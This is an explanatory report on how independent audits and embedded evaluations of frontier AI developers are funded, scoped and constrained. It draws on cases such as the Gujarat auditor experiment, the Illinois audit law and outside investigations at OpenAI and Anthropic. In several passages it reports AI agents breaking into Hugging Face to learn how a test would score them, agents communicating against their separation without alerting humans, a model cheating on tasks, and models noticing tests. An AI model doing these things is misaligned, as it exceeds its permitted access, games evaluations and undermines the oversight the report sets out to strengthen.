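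The best-known example of an auditor with a conflict of interest is Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. It adds that an AI auditor could also come to rely on repeat contracts from one developer, own shares in it or hope to work there. Shares are a particular problem because many qualified people have worked at AI companies, and former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time.

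An experiment in India examined how common the problem is and whether paying auditors differently would fix it, neither of which a single scandal can show.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, a state in western India, requires many factories with high pollution potential to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

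The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so the factories could no longer choose.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and nothing from the factory.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
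4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors routinely filed false reports and tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when 59% actually did.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

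The factories' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). The fall was modest overall, but it came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them. It also shows that changing this can improve how the audited companies behave, which the research on care inspections did not clearly show. But the four changes were made together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A reform that copied the central fund but left out the back-checks might achieve much less.

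Back-checks are harder for AI audits than for pollution audits, where a second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a developer's monitoring is good enough, and two honest experts could disagree. A second team could still rerun a sample of the tests on the same version of the model, or check whether quotations from internal documents are complete. This would catch invented or selective evidence, but not bad judgement.

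Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. If three organisations can assess biological risks and one has a conflict of interest, only two remain in the draw. Assigning the auditor would still help, because the developer could not drop an auditor for being critical. A public authority could assign auditors without a lottery by choosing from a short list and rotating them every few years.

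The factories also had a reason to act on honest reports, since the Gujarat regulator could impose serious penalties, including closure. American states have no comparable power over AI developers, so developers may not respond as the factories did. An honest audit might still lead to a fine, and it would give insurers, customers and journalists reliable information to act on.

Illinois is the obvious place to try having the state choose each developer's auditor and pay for the audit from a levy on all the developers it covers. This would require a change in the law, because Illinois currently leaves both the choice and the payment to the developer. There is precedent for a levy, since New York already charges large developers for running its registration scheme.

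### What counts as "meaningfully independent"

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its backers include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

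The letter calls for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent", keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. At a minimum:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- No payment or other reward should depend on its findings.

It also asks each company to bring in several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings, the access they received and the terms they agreed to.

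Anthropic's first choice of auditor seems to fail the second minimum condition. NPR reported that Accenture, the consulting firm whose staff Anthropic is bringing in, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. The two companies' press releases did not mention this potential conflict. A firm of Accenture's size can easily survive without Anthropic's audit fee, but it may not want to embarrass a business partner.

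In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones (Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). That approval right is hard to reconcile with the letter's call for full editorial control.

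The letter's minimum conditions would still let a developer choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee. A similar arrangement failed in Gujarat because auditors wanted to be hired again. The letter's demand for several evaluators and open disagreement should help, because an evaluator that overlooks a problem risks being contradicted. A developer may also choose good evaluators voluntarily. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called "credible partners". He noted that OpenAI was not forced to sign, which means it is also free not to renew the agreements.

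### Nonprofits that take no fees

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not charging developers. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens to use them. CNBC reported that METR also took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

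Critics of such arrangements argue that an auditor can depend on a developer for more than money. METR needs access to unreleased models to do its work, and a developer can withdraw that access. According to NPR, METR acknowledged in a report that working with non-public models and using AI products without paying the full cost "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR responds that it otherwise takes no payment from them.

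This deals well with fees but only partly with access. Free tokens are worth money, and an evaluator that specialises in non-public models has little work if developers stop sharing them. METR's openness about the conflict at least lets readers take it into account. A legal right of access would help more, because METR could then criticise a developer without risking its next project.

Donations can fund auditors without charging the developer, but they can stop, and donors may have their own interests in AI companies. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million. Commitments may cover several years, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the growth is large.

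### Commercial evaluators

Companies that charge for audits can attract investors, which can help them grow faster. Vals AI, a startup that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Larger consulting and accounting firms can also move trained staff onto a new line of work within months.

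But investors expect a return, and repeat business from AI companies is the easiest way to provide one. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft the federal proposal to license evaluators, so he has a stake in the argument, but the results from Gujarat support him.

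Accounting rules offer a partial remedy. Since 2002, US law has barred firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A similar ban would stop an AI auditor from selling the products of a developer it audits or helping that developer find customers. California's rule on business relationships may have the same effect, depending on how strictly the agency reads it.

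### Pooled, public and insurance money

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent. It conceded that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Its June policy framework also suggested licensing evaluators and funding new ones.

A pooled fund collects money from several developers, and a third party distributes it to evaluators. This breaks the link between individual reports and payments, provided the developers don't control the fund. If they do, an evaluator that upsets one of them could still lose its funding. A compulsory levy is safer than voluntary contributions because a developer can't stop paying after an unfavorable report.

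The sums would be small for the industry. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. A 0.1% levy on one company's annual revenue of $5 billion would raise $5 million.

Governments can also pay for evaluations out of taxes. Auditors funded this way are independent of developers but exposed to budget cuts and political pressure. A government that wants its own AI companies to beat foreign rivals might not welcome a report that recommends a delay.

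Insurers have a different motive, since they lose money when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie point to the origins of TÜV, Germany's safety inspection system. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The inspectors had good reason to find faults, because the association would have to pay for an explosion.

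Boilers were well suited to insurance because they exploded often enough for people to learn why. AI catastrophes are rare or have yet to happen, so insurers cannot price them from experience. The largest could also cost more than any insurer can pay, and beyond that point the insurer has no financial reason to prevent further damage. Insurance may work better for smaller, more frequent losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files.

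### How many auditors there are

Changing how auditors are paid won't help much if there are too few of them. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, while the developers it evaluates employ thousands. Two METR employees and a contractor carried out the Hugging Face investigation. Kevin Werbach, who directs the Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the evaluation sector is "not robust enough right now".

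If eight developers each needed an annual audit by a team of six lasting four months, the audits would take 16 person-years of skilled work each year, equivalent to about a third of METR's staff working full time. The sector could probably manage that by 2028, but most of its people already have other work, and many of them test models and have never audited a company.

Developers make the shortage worse by giving evaluators little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. An organisation with 50 people cannot keep a team idle in case a developer calls, so it has to take staff off other projects or turn the work down. Earlier notice would be easy for developers to give and would let the existing evaluators do more.

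## What an audit of an AI developer examines

Suppose a developer's safety framework makes two promises about every release. Staff will test whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a senior manager will approve the results. An outside auditor could ask three questions about this:

- Compliance: did the staff run the test, and did the manager approve the results?
- Adequacy: would this test and this approval stop a dangerous model?
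- Safety: is the model itself dangerous?

An audit can reach different conclusions about a company's compliance with its safety framework, the quality of that framework, and the safety of its model. For example, one company might run a weak test exactly as promised, while another skips a good test it had promised. Both models might be equally harmless, the first because it happens to know little biology. Only the first company would pass a compliance audit, although it has the worse framework.

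*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts outside checks by what the assessor does. Some confirm the developer's own work, some test the model by different methods, and some only provide the developer with extra experts. The table adds the Illinois audit and the broader audit that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Kind of check | What the outsider does | Question it mainly addresses |
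|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Compares the developer's conduct with the statute and its own framework | Compliance |
| Replication | Reruns the developer's tests | Compliance, and whether the reported results are accurate |
| Methodology review | Examines whether the tests measure the danger | Adequacy of the tests |
| Holistic review | Follows the developer's reasoning from results to decision | Adequacy of the safety argument |
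| Independent evaluation | Tests the model by its own methods | Safety |
| Organisation-wide audit | Examines models, hardware and management against the company's policies, the law and best practice | All three, with confidence that depends on the depth of the audit |

### From contract to report

Brundage and colleagues describe how an audit should run:

1. The auditor and the developer sign a contract that sets the scope, the aims, each side's duties and what the auditor may see.
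2. Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down its questions, its measurements and what will count as a pass, so that it can't adjust them to fit the findings.
3. The auditor reads records, interviews staff and tests models. It also checks that the version under test matches the one customers use.
4. The developer reads the draft and can correct factual errors or supply missing context. Its objections go on record, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining dispute.
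5. The auditor writes a report that gives its scope, exclusions, level of confidence, conclusions and reasoning. The company's board gets the full version and the public gets a summary or a redacted copy.
6. The conclusions lapse when something they depend on changes, such as the model version or its safety filters.

The last step is the hardest to fit into an annual audit, because a developer may replace its main model several times a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining matters that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring live systems automatically.

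### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

California and New York require large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois instead requires an annual audit, which the table sets out.

| Clause | What the act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later | When the auditor must finish |
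| Auditor's access | All "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of published documents | Whether the auditor may interview staff or test a model |
| Security | The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, insist on review at its own premises and impose confidentiality | How the auditor can later prove what it saw |
| Report | Whether the developer substantially complied; material deviations, with reasons and recommendations; a detailed assessment of internal controls; the auditor's staff, methods, sources and conflicts of interest; the lead auditor's signature | How confident the auditor is |
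| Redaction | The developer may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law. It must describe and justify redactions as far as those concerns allow | Who checks that the redactions are necessary |
| Retention | The developer keeps the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards | How long the auditor keeps its own files |
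| Publication | A summary and a redacted report on the developer's website within 30 days of receiving the report | How much detail the summary needs |
| Recipients | The emergency management agency and the attorney general get the redacted report | Whether either can demand the full one |

State officials can ask for access to the audit report, but the act gives them a version "with redactions". Yet the act's freedom-of-information exemption covers unredacted audit reports the state holds, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could presumably demand one in a lawsuit. But ordinarily the state might see no more of the report than the public does.

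The statute requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10. That section covers the framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risks, and it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents, register and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Latham & Watkins treats it as covering the whole act, while Wilson Sonsini describes an audit of the framework requirements.

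An auditor would check whether the developer follows its procedure for responding to incidents, because the framework must describe one. The auditor would not necessarily check whether the developer reported a particular incident to the state. A separate provision makes this slightly less clear, because it lets a federal law stand in for the Illinois act only if that law requires audits that cover incident reporting.

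The audit mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. Like California's law, Section 10 leaves the content of that framework largely to the developer and sets no minimum standard. A developer whose framework promises to test a model with a 50-question biology quiz therefore complies by giving the quiz.

There are two partial exceptions. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power, so it can report that a company is badly equipped to follow its own rules. The ban on false statements could also lead an auditor to ask whether a public claim about a model's safety is true. That would be hard to determine from documents alone, and the act excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

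A critical report does not automatically lead to a penalty. But a developer can be penalized for breaking the framework, and the attorney general could use the auditor's list of deviations as evidence. This gives the audit some force and also gives the developer a reason to dispute every finding before the report is final.

Illinois developers must start following a published framework on the day the audit duty begins. The first auditors may therefore have only a few months of conduct to judge, unless they also look at how a company followed the framework it already publishes for California.

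### What the EU's code asks of outside evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) summarises the terms for external testing of models in the EU's voluntary code of practice. A developer that signs the code should give external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to finish. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Access may count as appropriate if it reflects best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process, but the code doesn't explain what each involves.

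External evaluators have often had less than 20 days with a model. They had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues.

The code's terms for evaluators concern model safety, while the Illinois audit examines company conduct. A developer could satisfy both without any independent person judging whether its framework correctly distinguishes what is acceptable from what is dangerous.

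### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell apart audits that report the same result. An auditor might report finding no serious problems after three weeks with a model, or after three years inside the company.

| Level | Duration | Access and scope | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through an interface that lets the auditor switch safety filters off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
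| AAL-2, moderate | Months | One or more systems, with partial access to their internals; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
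| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

An auditor should word its conclusions to match the assurance level. At AAL-1, it might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, it might report that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. It could claim to have ruled out significant cheating only at AAL-4, which is why Brundage and colleagues compare that level to checking an arms control treaty.

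They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, but they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible without new technology.

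The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor can be right about one part of it and still mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues give four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the public model while staff use a riskier one internally.
- Engineers loosen a filter or add a tool after the test.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat does damage when software links many of its actions together.
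- The public product is secure, but a thief can reach the model weights through a poorly protected research system.

Illinois does not require auditors to state an assurance level, so two auditors could both write "substantially complied" after doing very different amounts of work. A reader would notice only by comparing how they describe their methods. The act also covers only catastrophic risks, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider other harms too, such as emotional dependence on AI.

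### How far inside a model an evaluator can see

Access levels measure what a developer lets an evaluator use, which is only one of the things that determine assurance. Charnock and colleagues define three:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. They might also learn which topics the developer excluded from the training data.
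- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. Evaluators also see some internal signals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and can train the model further on their own data. They learn how the developer ran its own tests.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can examine and alter the model's internal activity, and they get full reports of the developer's tests.

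Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result. They match these levels to the EU code's three meanings of "appropriate", but this is their own interpretation. The levels don't correspond exactly to the AALs. For example, Brundage and colleagues include the model's raw scores for each possible next word in AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box access.

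Deeper access makes evaluations more rigorous because a model's answers may not show everything it can do. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain information about them that further training can bring out. Evaluators who can see internal activity can also find hidden behaviours that prompts alone would miss. They are less likely to overstate a danger if they can rerun tests and check how the developer got different results.

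Giving outside evaluators this access also creates security risks. An outsider can work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities. A version of the model without refusals could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of weaknesses in the safety filters would help anyone bypass them. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

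Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that ordinary precautions can deal with most of the risk. A developer can let evaluators run approved operations remotely while the weights stay on its own servers, give them temporary accounts, or have them read sensitive documents on site. Other industries already use similar measures. More ambitious tools that would let each side keep its secrets are less mature. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tried one such tool, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

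Time and computing power also affect what an evaluation finds. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in one AISI test of hacking ability, a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could process improved its performance by up to 59%, and the results were still rising at the largest budget. An evaluator that stopped at the smaller budget would have underestimated the model. But longer evaluations can delay a release, and after 20 business days of further development, the model the public gets may differ from the one the evaluator tested.

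### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Safety training offers limited protection in such a model because an attacker can try to remove it. OpenAI therefore simulated an attack before release, training the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity to find out whether the result would reach "High", a danger threshold in its safety framework.

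In October 2025, METR published an account of its narrow review of OpenAI's method. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that proposed additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. The early results and transcripts METR received came from an older model, o4-mini.

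METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert score on all but ProtocolQA among four biology tests, so ProtocolQA could decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the attack training.

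OpenAI said it had incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations, while the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, a call for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it makes this decision through a "holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

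The review improved the tests, even though OpenAI allowed little time for changes. But METR could not judge whether the tests would lead to the right decision, because it never learned what score would have counted as too dangerous. An Illinois auditor could have the same problem if a developer promises in its published framework to act on a threshold that only it can interpret.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. METR says its conclusions did not change, and it disclosed the edit in a footnote. Readers still cannot assess the missing comparison, which concerned the same unresolved question about thresholds.

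### What a clean sample can prove

Auditors can't review everything an AI system does, so they take samples. For example, an auditor might pick 3,000 records at random from a developer's logs of an AI agent and find no violations of its safety rules.

If the agent broke the rules in one run out of 1,000, each record would have a 99.9% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 3,000 would be clean is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A higher violation rate would make a clean sample even less likely. An auditor who finds no violations in the 3,000 records can therefore state with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.

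A rate of 0.1% would allow 1,000 violations in a million runs. If there were only ten in that million, the auditor would have about a 3% chance of finding even one. The auditor would need about three million clean records to show, with the same confidence, that violations happen no more than once in a million runs.

The calculation also relies on assumptions that an AI audit can easily break:

- The records must be a random sample. If the developer chooses them, the limit means nothing.
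- They must be independent. If the 3,000 records come from 100 long sessions, and an agent that misbehaves does so throughout a session, the auditor really has 100 observations and the limit rises to about 3%.
- The auditor must recognise a violation. If it spots only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

Recognising a model's misconduct takes work. According to OpenAI, when METR evaluated GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that it had cheated on some of them, and discounting those cut the estimate to about six hours.

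If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, running more tests of the same kind makes the auditor more confident in a wrong estimate. For example, a model might follow the rules whenever it suspects a test but break them in 1% of ordinary runs. An auditor with 3,000 clean test records would report a violation rate of at most 0.1%, but a million ordinary runs would contain about 10,000 violations.

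Some evidence suggests that models notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI, gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered nearly every question correctly, so Apollo found little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control samples. Apollo's result therefore cannot establish that GPT-5.5 behaves the same way when it suspects nothing, though it may well do so.

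Sampling from real use avoids much of this problem, since the auditor measures the behaviour it cares about. The auditor still needs complete logs, because an agent that evades its developer's monitoring would keep the worst incidents out of them.

### How narrow an audit should be

Developers have reasonable arguments for limiting what outsiders examine. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because a company's own staff know its systems best. Few outside organisations can do the work securely and well. Rerunning all the tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may require secrets the company cannot safely share. The Forum therefore suggests that a targeted check may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, and that models close to one should get broader testing.

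OpenAI's playbook calls for evaluators to be precise, though not for narrow audits as such. It says evaluators should state which claim they tested, describe the system and the budget, and explain how they checked for cheating, refusals and flawed questions, as far as security and confidentiality allow. This is good advice and would prevent many misleading headlines. A report that one version of a model resisted one kind of attack is more useful than a vague assurance that the model is safe.

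The strongest reply is that if outside scrutiny depends on how close a model is to a threshold, and the developer measures that distance, a mistake in the developer's tests also reduces the chance that anyone will find it. The Forum accepts that reviewing methods cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments "in form but not in substance". They want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected.

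Cost is a weaker argument for the largest companies. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois requires to have an audit. Confidentiality is a better argument, but accountants already have a way of handling it. If a client withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor can qualify its opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions and to report whatever they could not examine. A developer could then keep information secret, but its customers and regulators would know the auditor had not checked it.

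## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator spends weeks or months inside the company and can watch staff make decisions, while an annual auditor mostly has to work out from records what the developer did months earlier. How much embedding reveals depends on who may enter, what they may see, whom they may question, what they may publish and who can end the arrangement. For now, each developer negotiates these terms with the evaluators it invites.

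### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its San Francisco offices to study what the agents had done. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their terms of access in almost as much detail as their findings.

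OpenAI first invited the outside evaluators for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI asked them back for 5 and 6 August. They then pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI asked them back again for 15 and 16 August.

On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers also had a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Cotra said in the article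 that the team learned only on its last day how the agents had organised themselves.

The outside evaluators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, an unreleased research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it off even to its own researchers.

METR had recently proposed that independent experts in investigations like this one be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not the main model. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.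 They could therefore describe what the agents did much better than they could explain why the main model had come to behave that way.

The scope was also narrow. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts".

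OpenAI published its own report on the full two months, and the investigators did not see it beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

Within their limits, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how an automated test would score the agents. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found no case of one alerting a human.

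### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people would need more than 20 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

The investigators therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits and eventually let the team process data ten times as fast as on the first visit. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

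Wijk and colleagues give three reasons for caution:

- **Mistakes.** One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain.
- **Credulity.** The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. In one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.
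- **Deception.** The investigators did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have.

Using another developer's model would have reduced the third risk, because it would have had less in common with the agents under investigation. But OpenAI would have had to send its logs to a competitor or let the team run an open-weight model on its own machines. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change as models improve. Future embedded evaluators will face the same choice, because they will also have far more logs than they can read.

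To test whether OpenAI had given it everything, the team took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. The test would have exposed a developer that handed over only the more flattering transcripts, but it could not expose records missing from both the messages and the transcripts, since OpenAI supplied both.

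### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. The two sides negotiated wording to mark what was missing, and the first page includes a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

Some of the redacted material bears directly on risk. OpenAI removed context about how it had trained and used the main model. The private report quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published report, which paraphrases some of the others.

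The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected how they drafted and edited the report, but they stand by their conclusions. The admission is unusually candid, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher without that worry.

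METR and Redwood worked under tighter publication terms on another project at OpenAI that summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and issued them devices that never left the building.

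The reviewers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. This time the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they expected more openness in future work. Unlike the Hugging Face report, the summary of the monitoring review does not indicate whether the reviewers thought something important was missing.

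### The September pledges

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. According to Reuters, he wrote that they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

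A promise of employee-like access is separate from a promise that the evaluator controls what to publish. An ordinary employee sees a great deal but may publish almost none of it, so such access is of little use to the public without that control.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. This is a real risk because so few organisations can do the work.

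### Anthropic and Faculty

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access "comparable to an employee's". They would observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to staff. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Faculty's tasks include testing models and safeguards, trying to provoke models into misbehaving, and assessing whether models act as their developer intends (alignment).

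Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the investment is for building capacity in independent evaluation. Accenture's press release describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety, so it is unclear how much will pay for people who examine Anthropic.

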